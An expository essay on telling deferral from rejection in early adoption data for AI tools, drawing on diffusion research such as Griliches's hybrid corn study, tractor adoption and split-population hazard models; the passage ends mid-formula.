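# Telling deferral from rejection in early adoption data for AI tools

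## Who counts as a non-user, and why early counts cannot tell delay from refusal

Some people adopt a new technology at once, some adopt it years later and some never do. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through a population, and they have studied it for most of a century in products as different as seed corn and home computers. Since the end of 2022, the same questions about who adopts and when have arisen for artificial intelligence (AI) tools, both chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and draft text on request, and the assistants that software companies now build into search engines, word processors and programming tools.

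Suppose a survey finds that 60% of one profession and 15% of another use a chatbot at work. To predict how many people in the second profession will use one in ten years, a forecaster has to guess what the other 85% will do. Most of them may be deferring, perhaps because they are busy or waiting for a lower price. Deferral, or postponement, means that a person does not use a tool now but later does, without any change of basic attitude. Or most of them may have rejected the tool. Rejection, or refusal, means a decision against the tool that holds for as long as the forecast runs. Both groups answer "no" when the survey asks whether they use a chatbot.

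### Seven ways of answering "no"

In fact that "no" can come from at least seven kinds of people. The examples here are invented, apart from the school ban.

| Kind of non-user | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Postponer | An accountant who means to learn a chatbot once the tax season is over | Time, money or price |
| Rejecter | A novelist who has read up on chatbots and wants every sentence to be her own | Her mind, or the product |
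| Opponent | An illustrator who refuses image generators and organises a boycott of publishers that use them | His mind, and his public position |
| Unsuited | A speaker of a small language in which every chatbot on offer writes nonsense | The product |
| Unaware | A retired farmer who has never heard of chatbots | News of the product |
| Barred | A pupil whose school district bans generative AI | The rule |
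| Dropout | A lawyer who used a chatbot for a month, caught it inventing a court case and stopped | The lawyer's experience of it |

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Some of these students would start using a chatbot as soon as the ban ended and others would still refuse, but nobody can count the two groups separately while the ban lasts. A forecaster does best to leave barred people out of the calculation and estimate separately how long the ban will last.

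Unsuited people also need to be counted separately. No available version is useful to them, whatever their attitude, so predicting whether they will adopt one means predicting how the products will change.

A better survey question would separate some kinds of non-user from the start. In *Rejection of innovations*, Vrain, Wilson and Andrews asked British consumers about 16 low-carbon digital products, such as smart heating and car-sharing apps, and offered four answers: current adopter, past adopter, non-adopter who has heard of the product, and non-adopter who has not. A yes-or-no question about current use would combine the last three. Even with four answers, the boundaries between groups are a matter of convention. *Individual Resistance to IT Innovations*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, counts someone who tested a technology briefly and gave it up as a non-adopter,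 and reserves "discontinuer" for someone who used it consistently before stopping. Millions of people have opened a chatbot once out of curiosity, so that choice alone could change how many of them are classified.

### Where the distinction comes from

Everett Rogers wrote the field's standard textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962; fifth edition 2003). *Detailed Review of Rogers' Diffusion of Innovations Theory and Educational Technology-Related Studies* quotes his definitions of adoption, a decision to make "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", and rejection, a decision "not to adopt an innovation". The definition of rejection doesn't mention time, so it covers people who are putting off adoption, like the accountant in tax season, as well as people who refuse, like the novelist.

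Rogers also divides rejection into active and passive. The course summary *adoption decision process* defines active rejection as considering the innovation and then deciding against it, and passive rejection as never considering it. This separates the novelist from the farmer, but the accountant fits neither category, and nothing in the scheme makes a decision final. In the 1983 edition, in the chapter *The Innovation-Decision Process*, Rogers stresses that people keep looking for information after they have decided, and that someone who has rejected an innovation may adopt it after meeting favourable messages about it.

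Rogers's best-known scheme sorts adopters by how long they wait, from "innovators" through "early adopters", "early majority" and "late majority" to "laggards". *Individual Resistance to IT Innovations* points out that this assumes everyone in the target population eventually adopts. The scheme has no category for people who never do, and a researcher who applies it before diffusion is complete will tend to count them as laggards.

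Marketing researchers Szmigin and Foxall, in a 1998 article on retail payment methods, divided resistance to innovation into rejection, postponement and opposition. *An exploration of consumer resistance to innovation and its antecedents* (Kleijnen, Lee and Wetzels, 2009) explored the same three forms through a literature review and focus groups. *Understanding the Mechanism of Consumer Resistance to Innovation* (Jana, 2022) quotes its definitions: rejection is "the active decision to not at all take up an innovation", while postponement is a decision not to adopt it "at that moment in time". Opposition adds conduct directed against the innovation, such as protest. In this literature, then, postponers and rejecters differ in what they intend to do later, which a count of users cannot measure.

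More recently, van Acker, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026) have argued in *Are We Conflating Innovation Resistance With Innovation (Non-)Adoption?* that resistance is separate from non-adoption because it involves feelings and beliefs as well as behaviour. They distinguish pure adoption, pure resistance, indifference (neither) and ambivalence (both). The paper is conceptual and gives no counts, but ambivalence is easy to illustrate with AI tools. An employee who uses the company's assistant because the manager expects it, and resents doing so, is counted as a user but may stop using it if the manager leaves.

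### What sets postponers apart

If people who are delaying and people who are refusing give different reasons for holding back, a forecaster could tell them apart by asking for their reasons. Heidenreich, Millemann and Jordanow (2022) tested this idea on consumer products in two steps in *Better late than never!*. Millemann's doctoral thesis, *Indifference, Resistance and Rejection in Consumer Adoption Processes* (2019), describes an earlier version of the work in detail.

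In the first step, 166 German consumers each recalled an innovative product they had noticed in the past six to twelve months but had not bought. They gave their reasons, then rated their chance of buying it later from 0 to 10. The 60 people who answered 5 or higher formed the temporary group, and the other 106 formed the continuous group. Four experts then matched the reasons to a list from earlier research, which had two main headings, "active" and "passive" resistance. Active resistance covers complaints about the product, for instance that it is risky or no better than what the person has. Passive resistance covers a general dislike of change and contentment with things as they are.

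The list accounted for 88% of the reasons in the continuous group but only 61% in the temporary group. Most of the remaining reasons had little to do with the product's merits, such as "I am broke", "Haven't had time yet" and "Not available on the market yet". The researchers grouped these under a new heading, "transactional" resistance, which covers time, availability, price and personal funds. It accounted for 38 of the 107 reasons in the temporary group and 20 of the 243 in the continuous group.

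The second step was a survey of 817 Germans. The researchers randomly assigned them to recall either a product they had passed over but would definitely buy later (the temporary group, 433 people) or one they would definitely never buy (the continuous group, 384 people). Transactional resistance was linked to the stated intention in the temporary group (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) but not detectably in the continuous group (0.04). Passive resistance had a stronger link in the continuous group (0.24) than in the temporary group (0.09). Active resistance had a strong link in both (0.51 and 0.45), with no significant difference between them.

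If the same holds for AI, "no time" would suggest delay and "I'm happy with the way I work" would suggest refusal. "It gets things wrong", which any survey of non-users is bound to turn up, would suggest neither. Price helps only partly. In the thesis, a lack of money clearly separated the groups, but the view that the product costs too much was associated with the intention in both.

These findings are tentative, partly because nobody checked afterward who bought what. Millemann cites older research in which only a fraction of people who intended to buy a product did so within twelve months, so some of the "temporary" group were probably refusers. Because assignment was random, the same person could also have landed in either group with a different product in mind, so the study compares pairs of person and product and provides little evidence about types of people. The second survey's outcome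 measure is also odd. For the temporary group, it was the stated likelihood of buying later, so the coefficient of 0.51, taken literally, means that the more faults people saw in a product, the likelier they thought they were to buy it. The tally of reasons in the first step is stronger evidence, although that sample was small and informal.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

A forecaster who has no data on people's reasons or intentions has only the number of users over time. For a successful technology, that number usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The standard explanation is that people learn from other users, so adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slows again once few people are left to learn.

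Rogers opens the textbook with a case in which adoption never took off. A health worker spent two years urging the 200 families of Los Molinas, a Peruvian village, to boil their drinking water, and persuaded eleven housewives. Local custom tied boiled water to illness. The worker had also persuaded women whom the neighbours saw as sickly or as outsiders, and few people copied them.

The simplest formula for the S is the logistic curve:

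y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here y(t) is the share using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share of the group that ends up using it. The speed is b, and m is the date at which use reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the formula shrinks to

y(t) ≈ K e^(−bm) × e^(bt)

The ceiling K now appears only in the product K e^(−bm). Halving K and making the halfway date m earlier by (ln 2)/b years leaves that product unchanged. Early figures therefore determine the speed b fairly well but the ceiling hardly at all.

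With a growth rate b of 0.6 a year, a logistic adoption curve that levels off at 100% and reaches half that level in year five passes through about 5%, 8% and 14% in years zero, one and two. A curve that levels off at 50% and reaches half that level fourteen months sooner passes through about 5%, 8% and 12% in the same years. By year ten, the first curve is at 95% and the second is at 49%.

### Two groups in numbers

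Delay and refusal are hard to tell apart in early counts even without an S-shaped adoption curve. The problem is easiest to see when people do not influence each other and each has a fixed chance of starting. The hazard is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in the next period. The never-adopter share is the fraction of a group whose hazard is always zero.

In group A everyone eventually adopts, with a hazard of 10% a year. In group B half the people never adopt, and the other half adopt with a hazard of 20% a year.

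| Year | Group A: all adopt eventually | Group B: half never adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |

Group A's adoption ceiling is 100% and group B's is 50%, but their adoption paths nearly coincide for three years. With perfect data, a forecaster could still recover each ceiling. If the ceiling is c and the yearly hazard among eventual adopters is h, new adopters make up ch of the group in the first year and ch(1 − h) in the second. Dividing the second year's intake by the first gives 1 − h, and dividing the first year's intake by h gives c. In group A the intakes are 10 points and 9 points, so h is 0.1 and c is 100%. In group B they are 10 and 8, so h is 0.2 and c is 50%. The second-year intakes differ by only one percentage point, even though everyone in group A eventually adopts and half of group B never does.

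An ordinary survey doesn't measure a subgroup precisely enough to tell A from B in year three. The gap between them is under three points, while a share near 25% in a sample of 300 people has a margin of error of about five points either way at the 95% level. The forecaster would need about 1,000 respondents from that one profession or age group to shrink the margin to the size of the gap, and about 2,000 to detect the gap four times in five. The yearly intake is measured even less precisely, because it is the difference between two surveys and includes the error of both. With 300 people in each survey, an intake of 8 or 9 points has a margin of more than five points.

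More respondents would not settle everything, either. In a hypothetical group C, nobody refuses, but half the people adopt quickly (a hazard of 18% a year) and half very slowly (2%). Group C reaches 10%, 18% and 25% in the first three years, between A and B or level with them, and 52% after ten. The slow half look like refusers for a decade, and most of them are still non-users after thirty years. A split-population model, which estimates the never-adopter share together with the hazard of everyone else, has to separate very slow adopters like these from people who will never adopt.

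### "Never" depends on the product, the price and the date

Whether the slow half of group C are refusers depends on how far ahead the forecast runs, and some delays have been very long. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. By Rogers's account, the British Navy adopted citrus juice in 1795 and the merchant marine in 1865. An observer in 1700 could reasonably have classified the navy as a refuser. By comparison, the "rejector" Rogers describes in Los Molinas got that label on two years of evidence.

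Whether someone is a non-user depends as much on the state of the product as on the date. Jana reports Szmigin and Foxall's view that people who reject an innovation may accept it after suitable changes, but also cites work on people who reject a thing before looking at it, whom changes are unlikely to win over. Some buyers "leapfrog", skipping several generations of a product before buying an advanced one. Price cuts can also turn non-users into buyers. *Individual Resistance to IT Innovations* gives the example of Apple, which cut the price of the first iPhone by a third in 2007 to attract people who had held off. Waiting can be sensible when a product is getting better or cheaper, and AI tools have been doing both.

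A forecast of refusal is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies which versions of the tools it covers. "Half of this profession will never use AI" might mean that in 2035 half of them will still decline a chatbot like those on sale in 2026, at 2026 prices, or that by then they will have declined every later version. The second claim is much stronger, and there is little evidence for it, because people in 2026 can only report their feelings about tools they know. The hardest case to classify is a refuser whose word processor starts drafting text by default. That person may become a user without deciding to, so the forecaster has to say in advance whether that counts as use.

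### Following the same people

A repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same question each time, gives forecasters the total number of users in each year. Only a panel, which goes back to the same people or firms, gives the gross flows, meaning how many start and how many stop. A change in the total shows only the difference between those flows.

The number of users can barely change even while many people start and stop. In *The Innovation-Decision Process* Rogers reports a study of Wisconsin farmers in which, in any given year, about as many people gave up an innovation as took it up for the first time. A flat total in such a case might be mistaken for a fixed group of users and a fixed group of refusers. Rogers also separates two reasons for stopping, disenchantment with the product and replacement by a better one. The difference matters for surveys that name a single product,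 because someone who has moved from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot would show up as a dropout.

Vrain and colleagues ran a panel of this kind, questioning 995 people in the summer of 2019 and again in late 2020, each about one of the 16 products. Of the 350 people who were using their product in the first round, 168 had stopped by the second. Of the 645 who were not using it, 22 had started. Two separate samples would have shown a steep fall in users but would not have revealed the 22 people who started. These figures are not adoption rates for Britain, since the researchers steered people towards particular products and a pandemic fell between the rounds.

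Yet two rounds still cannot tell delay from refusal. If all 645 people were slow, each with a 3.4% chance of starting, we would expect about 22 new users. We would expect about the same number if 65 were keen, each with a one-in-three chance of starting, and the other 580 would never start. A third round at the same interval would separate the two cases only a little, with about 21 more new users expected if everyone is slow and about 14 if most are refusers.

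## Hybrid corn and farm tractors: farmers with nothing suitable to adopt

Even a long panel can mislead a forecaster if the people in it had nothing worth adopting when the survey began. Corn farmers are the classic case. They planted hybrid seed on about 0.1% of US corn land in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960, as Sutch (2008) reports in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. Hybrids went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940, but Georgia and Alabama barely began switching until about 1948.

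In 1943, hybrids grew on 99.5% of Iowa's corn land and on very little of Georgia's. Most Southern farmers had not yet had a hybrid worth planting, but to a forecaster they would have seemed to be rejecting hybrids.

### A seed for each locality

Before hybrids, farmers grew open-pollinated corn. The wind carried pollen from plant to plant, and farmers kept seed from their best ears for the next year. To make a hybrid, a breeder first fertilises plants with their own pollen for four or more years, discarding the poor ones. The resulting inbred lines are uniform but weak. Crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some crosses yield more than the original corn. In 1918 Donald Jones, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed crossing two of these hybrids with each other, which made it practical to produce seed in quantity.

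A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, where the growing season, soil and pests are different, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" and set out to separate the delay in supplying suitable seed from farmers' delay in accepting it.

He had the share of corn acreage under hybrids, year by year, for 31 states and for 132 smaller districts within them. To each area he fitted a logistic curve, the S-shape from the previous section in a slightly different notation:

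P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed, K and b are as before, and the halfway date is now −a/b. Rearranging gives a straight line,

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

so that once K is known, ordinary least squares gives a and b. Griliches could then describe each area by its ceiling, its speed b, which he called the "slope", and its "origin". The origin is the date at which hybrids reached a tenth of their ceiling, which he took as the sign that good seed was on sale in commercial quantities. At that date a + bt equals ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so the origin is (−2.2 − a)/b.

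His estimates for some of the states show how far apart they were:

| State | Origin | Slope (b) | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Mississippi | 1945 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

On the fitted curves, Georgia reached half of its ceiling about fourteen and a half years after Iowa reached half of its own. Georgia's later origin accounts for a little over twelve of those years, and slower growth afterward accounts for the other two.

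Southern farmers took up hybrid corn late mostly because good hybrids for the South were bred late. Griliches measured each area's origin from what farmers planted, so the origin alone can't show whether seed was unavailable or ignored. If Georgia had had excellent seed in 1940 and its farmers had ignored it for eight years, its origin would still be 1948. As a check, he used the official yield trials to find the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the old varieties in each area. The ranking of areas by that date closely matched the ranking by origin (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the trial date came about two years earlier on average. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), his shorter account, dates the arrival of good hybrids to the early 1930s in the Corn Belt and the middle of the 1940s in the South.

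Hybrid corn reached southern farmers late for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Seed companies went first to areas where they expected to sell a lot of seed at low cost. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern farms each grew too little corn to justify the cost of such visits, so farmers there had to go to a store. Companies also found it cheaper to expand east or west than north or south, because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons and can often share a hybrid. The Southeast had insects and diseases that Corn Belt lines could not withstand, its public experiment stations produced little of importance before the mid-1940s, and private seed companies met obstacles there.

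### Slow acceptance after the seed arrived

Southern farmers also adopted more slowly once they had good seed. Three years after its origin, the fitted curve is at 70% of corn acreage for Iowa and 27% for Georgia. Seed supply can't explain this part of the gap, because shortages after the first few years were local and brief.

Griliches attributed most of the differences between states to profit. Breeders reckoned that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so a farm that got 40 bushels an acre gained up to eight bushels an acre, and a farm that got 15 gained up to three. Farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. Yield before hybrids and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in slopes between states and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. At the district level, with a measure of farm capital added, the three measures accounted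 for 39% of the variation in ceilings.

Hybrid seed was useless on some farms even though it grew more corn. A southern family that raised corn to feed itself, a mule, a cow and a few chickens had no market for a surplus. Planting hybrids could save land, but the family often had idle land already. Griliches thought such a family might reasonably never switch. A product trial would not identify this family as an unsuited non-user, because it would show the hybrid producing more corn.

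Rural sociologists objected to this account. They had interviewed Iowa farmers and found that contacts, education and habits shaped who adopted when. Griliches replied that such things may decide which individual is first or last, but mostly cancel out across whole regions. He conceded that poor corn land and poor people went together in the United States, so either could explain much of the same data. Farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt, in western Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas, help to separate the two explanations. They weren't especially poor, but their yields were low and erratic, and they were slow to adopt too. Adding an index of living standards to the comparison of states did not significantly help explain the speed of adoption.

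### The ceilings that moved

The ceilings are the weak point of the method, and they matter most to a forecaster. Griliches estimated them by plotting each area's figures on graph paper ruled so that a logistic curve appears as a straight line, then trying different ceilings (K) until the plot looked straight.

Georgia shows how much freedom this left him. The curve with his values has an 80% ceiling and a slope of 0.50. A curve with a 100% ceiling, a slope of about 0.40 and a halfway date a little over a year later stays within about three and a half percentage points of it from 1948 to 1956, when his figures end. By 1965 the first curve is at 80% and the second at 99%. The ceiling was this uncertain even though hybrids already covered more than two-thirds of Georgia's corn acreage by 1956.

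Griliches's lower ceilings proved wrong. He had expected hybrids to stop at 60% of corn acreage in Mississippi and 53% in Louisiana. In his 1960 account, adoption in the South was still rising, towards 70 or 80%. Robert Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) re-estimated the spread of hybrids with later data and better statistical techniques. According to Meyers and Rhode's *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (2020), Dixon found that farmers kept switching through the late 1950s and the 1960s, past Griliches's ceilings, until hybrids covered nearly 100% of the acreage almost everywhere. A forecaster who had taken Louisiana's 53% as final would have concluded that almost half of the state's corn land would never be planted with hybrids.

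The error came partly from fitting by eye and partly from changes in what farmers were offered. Sutch reports a trial in which a seed company planted side by side 41 of its popular varieties, released from 1934 to 1989. Yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of release. Hybrid seed also became cheaper relative to ordinary seed, costing about 3.5 times as much in the late 1930s and about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s, according to figures in Meyers and Rhode. A farmer for whom the 1945 hybrid was a bad buy might have found the 1960 one a good buy without changing their mind about hybrids.

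Griliches wrote in 1957 that southern ceilings might have shifted, but doubted that this mattered much to his results. Three years later he wrote that a ceiling "will change with the introduction of better hybrids". A fixed ceiling was acceptable for his purpose, which was to explain differences between areas, but it is a poor assumption for predicting the final level of adoption. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared a fixed-ceiling logistic with a version that allowed the ceiling to move, the technology to change and farmers to abandon it. The flexible version better fitted the spread of short-stemmed wheat varieties in the United States. Knudson also found that improvements in fertiliser affected the wheat's spread, so a ceiling can rise because of changes in another product.

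### When was hybrid corn worth buying in Iowa?

A forecaster who measures adoption from the date a suitable product went on sale needs to know that date, and even for hybrid corn in Iowa it is open to dispute. A company sold seed of a single cross there in 1924. Pioneer, the first firm devoted entirely to hybrid seed, opened in 1926 but did not distribute a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. The state's experiment station began supplying its own hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933.

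Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage over the old corn even in 1936. He accepts that they yielded more in the trials, but not enough to cover the extra cost of the seed. A bushel of hybrid seed cost $6 and planted two acres, so a farmer needed an extra $3 an acre to break even. With corn selling for at most 32 cents a bushel, that meant about nine extra bushels an acre, and the Iowa trials showed four to six. On this view, waiting was the sensible choice for an Iowa farmer in 1934. Sutch credits the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded Pioneer and still had a financial interest in it. He credits the later rush to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, when farmers saw one experimental hybrid stand up to dry weather.

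Meyers and Rhode point out that Sutch treats the price of seed as fixed, when companies set it according to the market. Some sellers also gave a farmer enough seed for half a field and took their payment out of the difference in yield at harvest, which removed most of the risk. Using records from Griliches's archive, Meyers and Rhode found that hybrids tolerated heat better than the old corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but found no such advantage in other states. So drought may explain the adoption of hybrids in Iowa without explaining it in the rest of the country.

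Accounts differ on when a suitable hybrid arrived in Iowa, with dates ranging from the late 1920s to the second half of the 1930s. That range matters a great deal in judging whether an Iowa farmer without hybrids in 1935 was slow to adopt them, but much less in comparing Iowa with Georgia, where the wait for a suitable hybrid was longer than the whole range.

### Tractors that could not work a cornfield

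Tractors raise the same problem within a single region and market. Manufacturers were selling them by about 1910, but farmers bought few before 1920. Adoption then rose steadily until about 1960. An observer in 1925 could have attributed the slow start to farmers' attachment to their horses.

Corn growers had a better reason not to buy early tractors, which had wheels set a fixed distance apart and were designed for ploughing and harvesting grain. A wheat farmer could use one for most of the heavy work. A corn farmer has to weed between the rows while the crop is growing, and a fixed-tread tractor would have flattened it. The corn farmer would still have needed horses, however cheap the tractor was. By the 1930s makers had a general-purpose tractor that could work between the rows and replace all of a farm's horses and mules. Corn Belt farms, which had bought few tractors until then, could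 now buy one that suited them.

This explains only part of the tractor's slow spread. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, describes a rival explanation by Manuelli and Seshadri based on costs. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell most sharply before 1920, yet few farmers responded. Farm wages were flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War, which made the labour a tractor saved more valuable. Their model, which uses the full cost of tractors and horses, including the workers each needed, fits the national pattern well. In the model, tractor quality rises only a little after 1935 and hardly at all after 1940.

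The two accounts are compatible, because a corn farmer needed both a machine that could do the job and a wage bill worth cutting. But they would have led to different forecasts in 1925, since the design account depends on what manufacturers were working on and the wage account on the price of hired labour. Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, found that both factors mattered in the earlier adoption of the mechanical reaper, which cut grain. Midwestern farmers with a lot of wheat bought it first. Farmers with less wheat followed after wages had risen relative to the cost of the machine and McCormick had substantially improved his original 1834 design, with a patent in 1845.

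A smooth national curve barely shows that some farmers had nothing suitable to adopt. Griliches noticed that only the worst Depression years, 1932 to 1934, left a visible ripple in the national tractor figures. The arrival of a tractor for corn farmers did not stand out. David argues that pooling the corn figures for all states would similarly produce one long, slow curve, and that an analyst who read its slope as a measure of farmers' keenness would underestimate how fast farmers moved where they had good seed.

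### Seed on sale but out of reach

David doubts that people who still don't use a product decades after it went on sale can be assumed not to want it, even in the case of American hybrid corn. Hybrids needed more fertiliser, more water, better weed control and enough credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest, and farms in the same county differed in all of these. He allows for "rational non-adopters", who know all about the seed and are right not to buy it.

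Tavneet Suri tested this idea on individual farms in a 2011 study of hybrid maize in Kenya. Hybrid maize had raised average yields there, but many farmers did not plant it. A single survey can't show why. Even if hybrid users harvest 50% more than other farmers, that may be because they have the best land and would harvest more with any seed. Nobody observes what the same farmer would have harvested that season with the other kind of seed.

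Some farmers in Suri's panel changed seed between rounds, so their harvests with and without hybrids can be compared on largely the same land under the same management. That comparison would be enough if every farmer gained the same amount from hybrids. Suri's statistical model allowed the gain to differ from farmer to farmer, and allowed farmers with different gains to make different choices. It used the yields of farmers who always planted hybrids, never did, started, or stopped to estimate what each group stood to gain.

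Some non-users had low net returns, so buying the seed would not have paid. Others had the highest estimated gross returns of any farmers, but poor infrastructure made seed expensive for them to get. A third group of farmers gained or lost roughly nothing by using hybrids and moved in and out of them from one round to the next.

The estimates for farmers who never planted hybrids are less secure than those for farmers who switched, because the model has to infer their hybrid harvests from other people's. Still, the mixture matters in practice, since a new road or a nearer seed shop would probably convert the farmers with high gross returns but do little for those whose land doesn't respond to the seed. Farmers on the margin are hard to count because they appear as new adopters in one round and as dropouts in the next, though their opinion of the seed may never have changed.

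### Dating the suitable version

Before calling a group reluctant, a forecaster should check whether a version that suits the group is on sale, and since when. The years before that date don't show whether the group was willing to adopt, so they should not count as years in which its members declined to. Excluding them removes most of the gap between Georgia and Iowa. With AI tools, the relevant date for speakers of a small language is when a chatbot could first write that language decently, which may be years after the launch of ChatGPT. For a clinic that may not send patient records to an outside company, it is when a good enough model first became available to run on the clinic's own computers.

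Researchers can explain away any amount of non-use by calling a technology unsuited to the group. Griliches came close to this when he predicted that, wherever farmers seemed to pass up a profit, a closer look would show that the change was less profitable than it appeared. Someone who always looks for such an explanation, and stops on finding one, will never identify a rejection. Researchers can avoid this by using evidence other than the group's own adoption to establish when a suitable version became available, as the yield trials did for corn. For an AI tool, that would mean tests on the group's actual tasks, at the price its members would pay. Firms that answer in a survey that AI is "not applicable" to them need the same check, since they may mean that no product fits or only that they have never looked for one.

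## Computers in American firms: a model in which some firms never adopt

Once a suitable product is on sale, a forecaster can record which firms buy it and how long they take. The marketing researchers Rajiv Sinha and Murali Chandrashekaran used such records to study cash machines in banks (1992) and personal computers in more than 3,000 American firms (1995). Both studies used a model in which some firms never buy. Researchers can use this model to estimate the share of never-adopters if the records cover enough years, which is doubtful for AI tools.

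### The assumption inside an ordinary hazard model

A hazard model describes waiting times. Its survival function, S(t), is the share of firms that still have not adopted t years after the product went on sale. If every firm has the same yearly hazard h, then

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a hazard of 10% a year, 35% of firms are still waiting after ten years, 4% after thirty and almost none after a hundred. Researchers usually let the hazard vary with a firm's size, its industry and the calendar year, but the share still waiting approaches zero unless the hazard does too. Fitting such a model therefore means assuming, before looking at the data, that every firm eventually adopts.

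Jaggia notes in *Identifiability of the misspecified split hazard models* that assuming the event eventually happens to every subject suits engineering and medicine, since all machines eventually break down and all patients eventually die. The assumption suits economics less well, because some unemployed people never find a job and most firms never go bankrupt.

### Prisoners who did not go back

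The economists Schmidt and Witte (1987) ran into the problem in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, a study of people released from North Carolina's prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. They had complete records for 4,618 people and followed them for about six years. They fitted their models to a random sample of 1,540 and used the other 3,078 to check the predictions.

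None of the five standard waiting-time curves they tried first fitted well. The actual hazard rose for a while after release and then fell faster than any of the curves allowed. The long-run predictions were worse, with the curves implying that between 52% and 94% of the people in the first sample would be back in prison within 25 years, although only 37% had returned by the end of the study.

Schmidt and Witte then added one more number to each model, the share of people who would ever return. In one of the best-fitting versions, that share was 45%. Among the 3,078 people held back for testing, the largest gap between the predicted and actual share returned fell from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5. A few studies with much longer follow-up suggested a long-run rate of about half, close to the 45% estimate.

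### Modelling "whether" and "when" separately

Applied to firms, the split-population model is

S(t) = (1 − c) + c·S0(t)

Here c is the share of firms that will ever adopt, so the never-adopter share is 1 − c. S0(t), the survival function of the eventual adopters alone, falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − c.

To estimate c, a researcher works out how probable the model makes each firm's record, multiplies these probabilities together and looks for the values of c and h that make the product largest. This product is the likelihood. Firms that adopted and firms that did not contribute to it differently:

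- A firm that adopted in year t must be an eventual adopter, and it must have waited exactly that long. It contributes c·f0(t), where f0(t) is the chance that an eventual adopter starts in year t.
- A firm that still hadn't adopted when the records stopped, in year T, may be a never-adopter or may only be slow. It contributes (1 − c) + c·S0(T), which adds the two possibilities together.

If c is 0.5 and eventual adopters have a hazard of 20% a year, a firm that bought in its second year contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.08, to the likelihood. A firm still without the product after three years contributes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.512, or 0.756. That firm's record alone can't show whether it will adopt later or never. The evidence on c comes from when the other firms adopted. If new adoptions fall off faster than a single shared hazard would predict, the model attributes the shortfall to firms that will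 never adopt.

Characteristics of the firm can enter in two places. The chance of ever adopting gets its own equation, usually a logistic one,

c_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γ0 + γ1·z_i)))

where z_i is some trait of firm i, such as its size. The hazard gets another equation with its own coefficients, and the same trait may appear in both. A large firm might be more likely to buy computers eventually and yet no quicker about it.

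Schmidt and Witte found such differences among their former prisoners. Sex, race and a record of hard drug use affected whether people returned but not how soon. Whether the original crime was a felony, or a crime against property, affected how soon they returned but not whether they did. Age, time served, earlier prison terms and alcohol problems affected both. Some of these results depended on the shape they chose for the waiting-time curve. With a simpler curve, age, earlier prison terms and alcohol problems no longer had a significant effect on timing.

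The model was much better at estimating the overall share than at picking out individuals. When Schmidt and Witte predicted that the 37% of people at highest risk would return to prison, they were wrong about 47% of them. Of the people they predicted would stay out, 28% went back. A forecaster who estimates that 40% of a profession will never use a chatbot should expect similar trouble identifying which people those are.

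### Banks and their cash machines, firms and their computers

Sinha and Chandrashekaran applied the method to the diffusion of new products as a "split hazard" model. Their 1992 data covered 3,689 banks, and their checks suggested that the results held under different assumptions about how waiting times were distributed. Gourlay and Pentecost also fitted a model of waiting times to cash machines, in the British financial sector between 1972 and 1997. The main factors they found included a firm's size, growth and profitability, and the prices it expected. Never buying a cash machine was reasonable for some banks. A bank with a single small branch and few cash withdrawals might have had no use for a machine at any likely price.

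A count of adopters treats a firm that bought one computer the same as a firm that bought a thousand. Chandrashekaran and Sinha's 1995 study modelled both when firms bought computers and how many they bought, for first and repeat purchases, while allowing for firms that never bought any. The same problem arises with AI tools, because a firm with ten trial licences for an assistant would count the same as one that had licensed it for every employee.

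The share of never-adopters estimated in such a study applies only to the products and prices in its data, as with the ceilings that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn.

### What the odds look like after three years and after ten

The model also gives a forecaster the chance that a firm which hasn't adopted yet ever will. Of all the firms, c·S0(t) are eventual adopters still waiting, and 1 − c are never-adopters. The chance that a remaining non-adopter is one of those still waiting is therefore

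c·S0(t) / (1 − c + c·S0(t))

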